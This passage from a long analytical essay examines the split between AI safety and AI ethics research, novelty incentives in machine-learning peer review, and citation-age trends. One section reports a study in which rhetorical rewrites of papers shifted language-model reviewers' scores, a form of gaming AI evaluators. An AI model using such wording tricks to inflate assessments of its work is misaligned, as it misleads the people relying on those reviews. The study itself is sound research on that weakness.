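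Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile, because the share of paths through the top 1% of authors falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, and the share also falls to zero in both null models. After they remove 200 authors, the top 5% in the real network still carry 50.8% of the paths, slightly more than the 47.5% with shuffled labels.

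Roytburg and Miller's study supports only two modest conclusions: few papers use both vocabularies, and authors probably collaborate within their own field more than chance would predict. It doesn't show that the fields depend on a few authors to connect them, or that researchers in each field ignore the other's findings. Researchers can read and cite people they have never worked with, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social separation. They also excluded preprints, partly to avoid counting papers twice, and this probably left out a larger share of safety research than of ethics research. Two dedicated ethics conferences supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, and safety had no equivalent.

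### How many safety papers are there?

Of the 102,329 conference papers, 2.8% are pure safety papers. Adding the mixed papers raises the share to 3.4%, and adding ethics papers as well raises it to 6.3%. Any judgement about whether the field neglects safety therefore depends on the definition used, since the broadest gives more than double the share of the narrowest.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used a different definition. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected by citation to 11 influential ones, then excluded any whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. This left 383 papers published up to November 2023.

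Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and one of its two representative papers is Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that directly address threats to human existence. They conclude that AI safety continues the engineering tradition that made aircraft and power stations safer, and that people can contribute to it without accepting predictions of human extinction.

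The review shows that a good deal of such work exists, but the proportions depend on how it searched. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics, so it brings in many papers on noisy data. The review leaves out forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss extinction far more. It also misses useful papers that don't contain any of the three words, which could include work on discrimination in lending or on catching a classifier's mistakes.

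A collection of safety papers can also include work that doesn't belong in it. For a 2026 study, the same two researchers expanded their list to 1,780 safety papers by adding work from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. The expanded list includes *Consistency Models*, a paper on generating images faster, which they filed under the risk of malicious deepfakes.

### Do the two fields study the same problems?

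*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences. It identified several shared problems, including models nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and data that change after training. Researchers in both fields also try to teach models human values. Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. For example, ethics researchers study facial recognition and people's right to challenge a decision, while safety researchers study sparse autoencoders and outsiders' tampering with an agent's reward signals.

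A language model then scored almost all the papers on how far each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. It classified 95.4% as "disengaged". Only 59 papers both discussed the other field seriously and connected the two. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores don't measure intent. A paper about a robot's grip counts as disengaged even though there is no reason for it to mention ethics research. A paper that cites the other field only in passing can also count as disengaged. The study has no null model, and we don't know how often papers in two neighbouring fields discuss each other, so 95.4% could be unusual or ordinary. The scores are also approximate. The researchers' agreement with the model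 was initially only 0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

AI safety and AI ethics research connect over values, and hardly ever over technical methods. About 30% of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 deals with making models robust to attacks or unfamiliar inputs, while 20% of the disengaged papers do.

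### One equation, two literatures

Robustness is also where the clearest case of parallel work appears. Suppose a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and nearly all the waterbirds in its training photographs are on water. It may learn to recognise the water and then fail on a duck in a field. One remedy is to divide the data into "environments" in which the backgrounds differ, and to use only features that mean the same thing in each:

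E[*y* | Φ(*x*) = *h*, *e*₁] = E[*y* | Φ(*x*) = *h*, *e*₂]

Here *y* is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, Φ(*x*) is the features the model extracts from photograph *x*, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are two environments. The equation requires that, among photographs with the same features *h*, the share of waterbirds be the same in both environments.

Now let *y* mean that a borrower repays a loan, Φ(*x*) be a credit score, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ be two ethnic groups. The same equation requires that if 70% of people with a certain score repay in one group, 70% of people with that score repay in the other. Fairness researchers had studied this condition by 2017 and call it "group sufficiency" or "test fairness". In 2019, researchers working on changed environments built a well-known method, invariant risk minimisation, on the same condition.

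*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) sets out this match and several others. The two groups had some awareness of each other's work, since the 2019 paper briefly mentioned treating groups of people as environments, but it did not connect the idea to a particular fairness criterion. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) also found that researchers had proposed "very similar methods" for the two problems, and that methods built for one often worked on the other.

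When group membership was not recorded, fairness researchers could still protect groups by searching for the division of the data on which a model does worst. Creager and colleagues adapted this idea to find environments automatically. On a standard set of bird photographs, a model trained the ordinary way was right 97.3% of the time overall but 60.3% of the time on its worst group, waterbirds on land, which had 56 training examples. Creager and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy to 78.7% and lowered overall accuracy to 96.9%. A method that was given the groups in advance reached 84.6% on the worst group.

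The benefit also ran the other way. On census data in which the link between income and a person's race and sex reversed after training, their method was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a method from fairness research. However, their method needs a first model that has learned the misleading feature, and it failed when that model had mostly learned the right one.

This is mathematics duplicated between fairness and robustness research. Whether it also counts as duplication between safety and ethics again depends on definitions. Roytburg and Miller include "distributional shift" in their list of safety keywords, but many people who study it would not call themselves safety researchers.

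### An accident or a reasonable split?

If the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research is an accident, it wastes effort on both sides. Roytburg and Miller take roughly this view, blaming separate conferences, funders and departments more than any intellectual barrier. The values of the two fields don't explain why the same equation has several names.

Others see good reasons for the split. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. The two groups disagree about what matters and what counts as a useful answer, and a joint conference would not settle that. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on shared problems but accept that merging the communities may be undesirable, since separate groups can pursue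 independent lines of inquiry.

Methods borrowed from robustness research run into the same disagreements about what fairness means, and cannot settle them. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested techniques that make a model's internal features similar across groups. As the groups' true outcomes became more unequal, one kind of technique kept the gap in error rates small, at 0.03, but the gap in how often each group received a favourable prediction grew from 0.01 to 0.32. This is a success if fairness means equal error rates, but a failure if it means equal rates of favourable predictions.

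Separating the two fields is harder to justify where a safeguard from one affects the concerns of the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A team that measures only toxicity would record an improvement and miss the bias. They also cite a proof that making a model both robust and private is harder than doing either alone.

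## Do claims of novelty help papers get accepted?

Conference reviewers may keep literatures apart without meaning to. If they prefer papers that look new, authors have an incentive to rename old ideas and to understate how closely they follow earlier work. Whether this happens depends on the written rules and on what reviewers reward in practice.

### What the rules ask for

None of the leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) requires a paper to present a new method. NeurIPS told its 2026 reviewers that a paper can be original if it offers new insight into existing methods or combines known techniques for well-explained reasons. ICML gave much the same advice. ICLR asked its 2026 reviewers to consider whether a paper contributes new knowledge, and told them not to reject it merely because it fell short of the best published results.

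Novelty still counts, though. ICML reviewers rate originality from 1 to 4, and ICML lists "well-known results" as an example of a reason to give a paper the lowest of six overall recommendations.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is more permissive. Its *Acceptance Criteria* require only that the evidence supports the claims and that some readers would find the results interesting and clearly explained. The editors deliberately avoid the word "novel", and reviewers are not allowed to reject a paper because its method isn't novel enough. Novelty still matters for honours, since TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* reserve the "Featured" certificate for papers whose contributions are significant and novel.

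Individual reviewers can be stricter than the official definitions. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) quotes an ICLR reviewer who faulted a paper for "procedural integration of existing components". The reviewer also found no analytical insight in the paper, which would be a valid objection under ICLR's rules.

### Ratings and decisions at ICLR

In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate each paper's technical novelty (roughly, new methods or theory) and its empirical novelty (new experimental findings). *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) compared these ratings with the conference's acceptance decisions. For each kind of novelty, it used the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers closely agreed.

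| Reviewers' rating | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| High technical novelty | 88 | 12 |
| Low technical novelty | 1 | 99 |
| High empirical novelty | 95 | 5 |
| Low empirical novelty | 1 | 99 |

If a high rating predicts acceptance and a low one rejection, the technical ratings matched the decision for 187 of 200 papers (93.5%) and the empirical ratings for 194 (97.0%).

These figures don't show that novelty causes acceptance, partly because the samples leave out papers with middling novelty ratings. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, and reviewers rate 100 as highly novel, 100 as not novel and 800 as in between. If the ratings match 94% of the decisions on the extreme papers but do no better than a coin toss on the rest, they match only 59% of all decisions. Most of the competition is among the papers in the middle. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance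 Says Less Than It Used To*, found that fewer ICLR papers now receive clearly high ratings and more cluster near the cutoff, where ordinary differences of opinion decide the outcome.

The ratings also follow overall quality. ICLR asked for a single score for "novelty and significance", so reviewers could not rate novelty separately. A reviewer who had already decided to recommend a paper may have rated its novelty generously. The ratings would then match the decisions even if novelty had no influence on acceptance.

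Liu and Zhai found signs of this when they had eight automated systems score the same papers for novelty. Seven hardly tracked the reviewers' ratings. The eighth, a language model, was given each paper's title and abstract alongside related earlier work, and its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. When Liu and Zhai replaced the related work with material retrieved for a random other paper, the correlation was still 0.68, so the model could predict the ratings almost as well without the relevant earlier work.

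They add that the correlation disappears among accepted papers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample had high ratings, so there were few differences for any system to detect.

In one of Liu and Zhai's tests, a language model predicted ICLR's decisions almost as well from a paraphrased abstract (an AUROC of 0.846) as from the original (0.865), so the exact wording mattered little. Liu and Zhai conclude that the model was mostly judging quality from the abstract. But the paraphrases kept every claim, including any claim of novelty, and their tests can't rule out that the model could also have been responding to claims of novelty.

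### Studies of the claims themselves

In *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, Yang and Zhang (2026) studied 15,328 papers published with their reviews from 2016 to 2021 in *Nature Communications*, a journal mainly for the natural sciences. They measured how much of each introduction advertised the paper's contribution, and how many of its words were promotional, such as "unique". They scored a paper as more novel if it cited pairs of journals that other papers rarely cite together.

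Promotion was barely correlated with novelty. The two coefficients were 0.05 and 0.02, and the larger accounts for less than 0.3% of the variation. The true relationship could be stronger, because the novelty measure is crude and detects borrowing from a distant field only when a paper cites that field.

Yang and Zhang found that, among the most novel third of papers, reviewers were slightly more positive about novelty when the introduction was more promotional. Promotion, discipline, year and the other factors in the analysis together explained about 1.3% of the variation in reviewers' scores. They conclude that excessive promotion "backfires" for less novel papers, but their estimates for the least novel third are slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since the journal had accepted every paper in the sample, the study can't show whether promotion affects acceptance.

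Articles that claim novelty in their abstracts also get higher scores from ChatGPT on average. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) studied 99,245 journal articles from all fields that UK universities had submitted to a national research assessment. ChatGPT scored each article from 1 to 4 based only on its title and abstract. About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of 282 phrases such as "a novel approach". Articles with these phrases scored an average of 0.08 to 0.11 points higher than those without, depending on the broad group of fields.

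The difference was largest for originality. In engineering and the physical sciences, abstracts with these phrases scored 0.10 points higher for originality and 0.01 points lower for rigour. This doesn't prove that the phrases raised the scores, because researchers who really did something first have more reason to say so.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested experimentally whether a paper's wording affects its review scores. They took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions and had two language models rewrite them in twelve ways, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Five language models then reviewed the originals and the rewrites on a ten-point scale. The table shows the average change from the original score.

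| What the rewriting changed | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of novelty and other claims | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Breadth of the conclusions | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

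Cautious wording about novelty lowered scores by nearly twice as much as assertive wording raised them. An author who plainly describes a method as a small extension of earlier work might therefore lose more points than a boastful author gains. Rewriting alone can't explain the difference, since changing vocabulary and sentence structure had almost no effect.

Some rewrites may have changed more than the tone. The rewriting models could alter captions, tables and the presentation of results, and the automatic checks covered only items such as citations, equations and code. The effects also varied between reviewing models.

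These results matter for real conferences because ICLR allowed its 2026 reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it. But people may react differently from language models. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study of 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund in which people were more likely to fund proposals that human reviewers rated as more novel, but ChatGPT was not. None of this research measures how much a claim of novelty affects whether a human reviewer accepts a machine-learning paper.

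### Does a new name make a method look distinct?

Even a modest reward for novelty could divide a literature if it encouraged authors to invent names. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that acronyms in the titles of NeurIPS papers rose from 0.33 per 100 words in 1987 to 3.21 in 2024. Researchers use 88% to 89% of machine-learning acronyms fewer than ten times, compared with 79% of acronyms across science. Sensational language in NeurIPS abstracts, including claims of novelty, rose by about half between 2015 and 2024.

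All the NeurIPS papers had been accepted, so we can't tell from them whether names or hype improved a paper's chances. Some of the acronyms belong to new datasets or systems that needed a name. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that AI writing assistants contributed to the recent increase in hype.

There is better evidence that the way reviewers check novelty favours renamed work. *PRISM* (2026) checked novelty judgements in reviews by people and language models against the earlier literature. Finding no close match supports a judgement that a paper is novel, whereas a judgement that it isn't novel requires a specific earlier paper. A reviewer who searched only for "Outlier Exposure" could miss a paper that calls much the same method "background modeling", and the failed search would then support the claim of novelty.

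### Who gains from a vague term?

Authors can also benefit from familiar words with more than one meaning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that many AI terms combine a narrow technical meaning with a richer everyday one. Researchers and companies benefit from the everyday meaning, and can retreat to the technical one when challenged. The paper calls this "glosslighting".

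Two of their examples come from safety research. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI and human values, but researchers often measure something much narrower, such as how well a model matches recorded preferences. "Hallucination" suggests a mind that misperceives the world, but a researcher can say it means only a statistical error. Another example is the field's own name, "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy coined in 1955 to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop. The name also separated his approach from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics.

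The McCarthy case shows that a new name can serve a strategic purpose, but the broader argument relies on selected examples. LaCroix and colleagues don't measure whether vague terms bring more funding or better reviews. Their argument requires only that the ambiguity's effects be foreseeable and that institutions reward it, not that anyone intend it. This is fairer to individuals but makes the argument harder to test, because ordinary drift in meaning could produce the same vocabulary. The word "hallucination" changed meaning as it passed between fields, and drift explains that history at least as well as their account does.

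Researchers could test whether vagueness helps a paper get accepted by comparing reviews of the same paper with and without an explicit definition of its main term. If it does, the version without the definition should score higher.

### Narrow comparisons and unwelcome results

A narrow comparison, such as testing the error detector ConfidNet only on tissue images, can make a method look better than it is. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that reviewers reward papers for emphasising the comparisons they win, at least when the reviewers are language models. It did not test whether this leads authors to choose weak methods to compare against.

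Conference rules let authors compare their method with only a narrow set of alternatives. At ICLR, reviewers can't reject a paper for lacking a comparison with work that appears only on arXiv, or that came out in the two months before the deadline. This is fair to authors who could not have known about that work. But it also lets authors ignore a strong rival method if its inventors haven't published it at a peer-reviewed venue. ICLR encourages authors to cite such work if they know of it, and reviewers can point it out.

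Reviewing rules are clearer evidence of a barrier to negative and confirming results. NeurIPS created a category for negative results in 2026, but submissions must be highly original and their results must contradict a popular belief. The *reviewer guidelines* of a 2026 workshop on language model failures also list novelty among the criteria, and the workshop offers an award for the most surprising negative result.

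If a team re-tests a popular hallucination detector and it fails, the result may be surprising enough for the NeurIPS category. A finding that the detector works as well as its inventors reported would be neither negative nor surprising. The team could submit it as an ordinary paper, but would have to persuade reviewers that the confirmation offers new insight. A field that publishes failures but not confirmations will underestimate how often its methods work when re-tested.

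TMLR is more open to replications. It invites reproducibility studies and has a certificate for them, but it expects lessons beyond the original paper and rejects papers that merely re-implement an idea somebody has already reproduced. A second successful replication is therefore hard to publish even there, although it could make the evidence considerably stronger.

### The case for requiring novelty

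Asking authors to show what is new also makes them find out what has already been done. NeurIPS reviewers check whether a paper makes clear how it differs from earlier work and cites that work. ICML asks authors to distinguish their contributions from closely related work. TMLR avoids the word "novel" in its criteria, but it rejects papers that falsely claim novelty over published work. Without such rules, authors would have less reason to look for earlier versions of their idea, and duplicated work would be easier to publish.

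Reviewers seem to take the job of checking novelty seriously. For *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) read reviews of 182 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and found that reviewers checked authors' claims against earlier research and pointed out missing comparisons. Liu and Zhai collected reviews of 8,294 ICLR papers and found about 64,000 sentences that mention a citation, or nearly eight per paper. Some of these sentences will be unrelated to novelty, but reviewers are evidently discussing earlier work.

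Reviewers often disagree about novelty, though. In the study by Afzal and colleagues, two reviewers of the same paper reached matching conclusions about its novelty only 62.8% of the time, as judged by a language model. This figure may not apply to typical papers, because the researchers picked papers whose reviews discussed novelty at length. Inexperience may be part of the problem. In its 2027 policies, ICLR acknowledges that people at the very start of their research careers may be unable to judge a finding's novelty.

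Conference organisers have tried to stop reviewers from dismissing papers as unoriginal without evidence. In 2025 NeurIPS told reviewers to provide references if they say a paper lacks novelty. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to major language-processing conferences, has let authors report unsupported "not novel" criticism since October 2024. These rules protect authors from lazy reviewers, and the references help authors connect their work to earlier research. However, the rules also help authors whose terminology hides their work's connection to earlier research, because the burden of proof is on the reviewer.

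Novelty requirements probably both prevent and encourage duplicated work. They prevent it when a reviewer knows the earlier paper, but when no reviewer does, they encourage researchers to present existing ideas under new names. Researchers could estimate the first effect from ICLR's public reviews by counting how often a reviewer names a paper that already contains the main result. Counting the duplicates that were accepted would be much harder.

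### Safety papers

None of these studies reports separate results for safety papers. Liu and Zhai's samples come from all of ICLR, and the studies of *Nature Communications* and the UK assessment cover many fields that have little to do with AI. LaCroix and colleagues discuss safety vocabulary, but they don't look at how reviewers respond to it.

Conference rewards may not explain most of the fragmentation in safety research. Disputes over missing citations arose in mechanistic interpretability even though its researchers had mostly published on blogs and forums, where they didn't need reviewers' approval. Bloggers may also want credit for being first, but limited contact with the older community is a simpler explanation. Reviewers from that community might have supplied the missing references.

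Researchers could run a first test with the ICLR ratings from 2022 and 2023. They could pick out the safety papers, including those with middling ratings, and check whether novelty predicts acceptance more strongly for safety papers than for other papers with similar correctness scores. They could then compare papers that introduce a new name with papers that use an existing one. These comparisons would not prove that the name caused the decision, but they would show whether safety researchers have an unusually strong reason to invent new names.

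## Does fast publication make researchers forget older work?

Reviewers must keep up with the literature to check a paper's novelty, and that is getting harder. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so monthly submissions doubled in eight years and then nearly doubled again in two. At the September 2026 rate, arXiv would add nearly half a million papers a year to a collection that stood at 2.98 million in March 2026, according to its *Monthly Submissions* (2026) page.

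Computer science has grown quickly too. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2022* shows 5,503 computer science papers for January of that year, including papers cross-listed from other subjects. Its *Authors and titles for January 2026* lists at least 10,471. Spending one minute on each of these would take more than four working weeks. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026.

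Boboris says that AI tools are contributing to the increase by speeding up parts of research. arXiv allows authors to use AI as a tool, but the counts don't show what share of the papers they wrote with it. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers per calendar month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received about 42,000 papers that month.

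### Are bibliographies getting younger?

*Citation age* is the time between a paper's publication and that of a work it cites. If a 2020 paper cites one work from 2010 and one from 2000, its average citation age is 15 years.

*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined the references of 71,568 papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of natural language processing research. About 62% of the cited works came from the five years before the citing paper, and about 17% were more than ten years old. The share of references at least ten years old reached about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021. Singh and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the rise of deep learning and a surge in the number of papers, but acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish causes.

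But the average reference list grew by 42% over the same seven years. A typical paper with 20 references in 2014 would have cited six old works, while a comparable paper in 2021 would have had 28 references, five of them old. Most of the fall in the share of old references therefore came from adding recent ones rather than dropping old ones.

*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared NLP with other fields using about 300,000 arXiv papers from 2013 to 2022. The table gives the average citation age in years for eight of the paper's 15 fields.

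| Field | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| NLP | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Particle physics (phenomenology) | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Mathematics (partial differential equations) | 14.9 | 17.2 |

The average for the first four fields, which Nguyen and Eger group as AI, fell from 12.2 years to 6.7. The "artificial intelligence" category inflates this fall because its average was unusually high in 2013 and dropped to 12.2 years in 2014. Without that category, the average still fell from about 10.5 years to 6.6.

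Both studies took their reference lists from the database Semantic Scholar. When Nguyen and Eger checked some of the lists by hand, they found missing and wrongly assigned references, especially for older papers. They put the share of NLP references at least ten years old at 14% in 2013 and 3% in 2022, far below the 30% and 17.5% that Singh and colleagues reported. The two studies used different collections of papers, but that seems unlikely to explain such a big gap. These problems make the size of the trend less reliable than its direction.

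*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) covered 20 fields from 1980 to 2023, using a sample of 1% of each field's papers from OpenAlex, a database of about 240 million papers. The average citation age over the whole period was 9.4 years for NLP papers, 10.1 for computer science and 14.9 for history. The share of NLP citations to works more than ten years old peaked in 2015 and had since fallen by 12.8%. The drop from the peak was 5.5% in machine learning and 2.2% across the 20 fields.

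The two comparisons reached opposite conclusions. Nguyen and Eger think it natural for researchers to cite newer papers when a field grows fast, since most of the work available to cite is new. Wahle and colleagues reply that many fields have turned towards recent work, and that growth doesn't explain the shift.

### What random citation would produce

Suppose a field is 50 years old, and its researchers pick references at random from everything published in earlier years. They have no preference for new work and forget nothing. If the field produces the same number of papers every year, the average reference is 25.5 years old.

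If output doubles every two years, each year produces about 1.41 times as many papers as the year before. Going back in time, each year's output is 0.707 times that of the year after it, so the average age is

1 / (1 − 0.707) = 3.4 years

Half of the earlier literature is then at most two years old. The table adds two slower rates of growth.

| Annual output | Average age of references | At least ten years old |
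|---|---|---|
| Constant | 25.5 years | 82% |
| Doubles every ten years | 13.3 years | 52% |
| Doubles every five years | 7.7 years | 29% |
| Doubles every two years | 3.4 years | 4% |

A bibliography of mostly recent papers is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. But steady growth can't explain a fall in the average citation age. If the field keeps doubling every two years, the average will still be 3.4 years a decade from now. It will fall only if growth speeds up or researchers change what they cite. In three of the four AI fields, citation ages hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, which is what we would expect if growth had stopped accelerating.

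We can roughly compare NLP with this benchmark. Submissions to the main ACL conferences rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, doubling every 3.8 years. At that rate, citations chosen at random would be 6.0 years old on average. NLP papers on arXiv doubled about every 1.8 years, which would give an average of 3.1 years. The actual average in 2022 was 6.2 years, so by either measure NLP researchers cited work that was, on average, at least as old as a random selection.

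This calculation is too crude to settle the dispute, because it assumes that the field always grew at the same rate. Slower growth before 2013 would have left a larger share of old papers to cite and raised the expected age. The arXiv figures also overstate growth, since some of the increase came from researchers who had previously published elsewhere.

The case against the growth explanation is weaker than it looks, though. Wahle and colleagues tried to adjust for growth by dividing a field's average citation age by the logarithm of its number of papers that year, and the adjusted figure for NLP still fell by 10.4%. But this adjustment works in the wrong direction, because it lowers the figure as a field grows. If a field's output rose from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 while its average citation age stayed at ten years, the adjusted age would fall by 25%.

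They also found only a weak correlation (0.19) between the number of NLP papers and citation age. That doesn't rule out growth as an explanation either, because the expected citation age depends on how fast a field is growing, and a large field that has stopped growing can have a very old literature.

Particle physics is a better test of whether fast publication is to blame. A physicist founded arXiv in 1991, and particle physicists have long posted their papers there before peer review. Yet the average age of the work they cite rose by more than three years between 2013 and 2022. During that time, the category in the table grew only from 4,642 papers a year to 5,174. Quick posting evidently doesn't make researchers cite newer work in a field that is growing slowly.

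Online publishing may even have helped researchers find older work at first. Singh and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Alex Verstak and others, which found that 28% of the works that computer science papers cited in 2013 were at least ten years old. That share had risen by 39% since 1990, and Verstak and colleagues attributed the increase to easier access and searching.

### Age is a poor measure of forgetting

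Singh and colleagues define "citational amnesia" as a tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past. They acknowledge that they can't measure this directly, because experts would have to judge which works are good and relevant. They instead measure how old the cited works are.

The difference matters because researchers also overlook recent work. The 2026 hallucination labels resemble a 2024 scheme that their paper didn't cite, and the chest X-ray study didn't cite a closely related paper from nine months earlier. Adding the missing papers would probably have lowered the average age of the references in both bibliographies. Even the language research that critics accused mechanistic interpretability researchers of ignoring was often only about five years old.

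A falling citation age may therefore accompany better use of the literature, if researchers are finding more of the relevant new papers, or worse use, if they are copying recent references from each other. To tell these apart, someone would have to take a sample of papers, ask experts which earlier results each should have cited, and count how many are missing.

### Why large fields keep citing the same papers

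Fast growth could also slow a field by making it harder for new papers to get noticed. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, across 241 Web of Science subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers, citations concentrate on papers that are already well cited. The table shows how citations were divided in electrical and electronic engineering as the field grew.

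| Papers per year | Top 0.1% of papers | Top 1% | Bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each field and compared the ranking with the next year's. The expected correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

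They suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers may make sense of a new paper by relating it to work they already know, which encourages authors to cite familiar papers. And when many new ideas arrive at once, readers divide their attention among them, so none spreads through the whole field. In a small field, a successful paper typically took nine years to join the top 0.1%. In the largest fields it took less than a year, which suggests that papers there become famous almost at once or not at all.

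Large fields also tend to be older, and age could produce the same pattern. Chu and Evans tried to separate the effects of size and age in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. After they controlled for the year and for fixed differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09. A hundredfold increase would add 0.18, compared with the 0.49 difference between 0.25 and 0.74. Size seems to matter, but other factors probably explain more than half of the original gap.

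The comparison of the same researchers at different times is more convincing. In electrical engineering, when the field was ten times larger, a given author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%. The arrival of new researchers with different habits can't fully explain this increase.

*The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in 16 collections of papers from 1980 to 2019. It defined the "elite" as the papers that together receive 80% of a year's citations. The elite became a smaller share of the literature, and in nearly every field its average age rose by almost five years.

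To see whether growth alone could cause this, they simulated a literature in which each new paper makes ten citations. On average, eight go to papers that already have citations, with the most-cited papers most likely to be chosen, and two go to uncited papers from the past two years. Faster growth made citations more unequal and the ranking of the most-cited papers more stable. They explain that when many new papers appear, each gets too few citations to compete with established ones. This explanation is incomplete because more new papers also make more citations. They accept that the simulation can't show how much of the real trend comes from growth.

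*The Memory of Science* (Pan, Petersen and colleagues, 2016) seems to contradict these results. It analysed 837 million references from 1965 to 2012 and found that citations had become less unequal, mainly because fewer papers went uncited. But it counted only the citations each paper received in its first five years, so citations could have become more equal among recent papers while famous old papers took a larger share of the total.

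### How recent bibliographies and a fixed canon can coexist

A field's bibliographies can get younger even as its most famous papers get older. Suppose 10,000 papers appear each year, each with 30 references. Three of those references are always to the same famous works, which are ten years old. The other 27 are to papers from the previous two years, spread evenly over those 20,000 papers.

The average reference is only about 2.4 years old. Yet three famous works each receive 10,000 citations a year, while recent papers average 13.5. Next year, researchers will cite a new set of recent papers and the same three famous works, so the top of the ranking won't change.

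In this example, nobody cites a good but little-known paper from five years ago because it is too old to count as recent and not famous enough to count as a classic. Yet reading it might save someone from repeating an experiment. The average age of cited papers can't reveal this gap, because a mix of recent papers and classics can have the same average as a list that includes papers from the years between.

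Real fields are less extreme. *Research Explosion* (He, Sun and Lu, 2023) found that between 1960 and 2015, reference lists grew longer and came to cover both older classics and very recent work, especially in papers that became well cited. Pan and colleagues found that the share of references to works between about six and 50 years old rose by about 25%, which suggests that researchers were not neglecting the work in between. But both studies cover science as a whole and end before most of the recent growth in AI.

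NLP's canon appears to have become more stable as the field's papers have cited more recent work. Wahle and colleagues ranked older NLP papers by the citations they received in successive periods. For the earlier periods, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.14 to 0.16. Between 2010–2015 and 2015–2020, they ranged from 0.28 to 0.46. Some of the increase may come from the method, because the later periods were shorter and closer together, leaving less time for rankings to change.

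### Posting first

A preprint has a public date, so authors can prove when they announced a result. This protects a small team whose paper spends a year in review while a better-known group publishes the same idea. It also gives researchers a reason to post a paper first and search the literature properly later, because another group could announce the same result if they wait.

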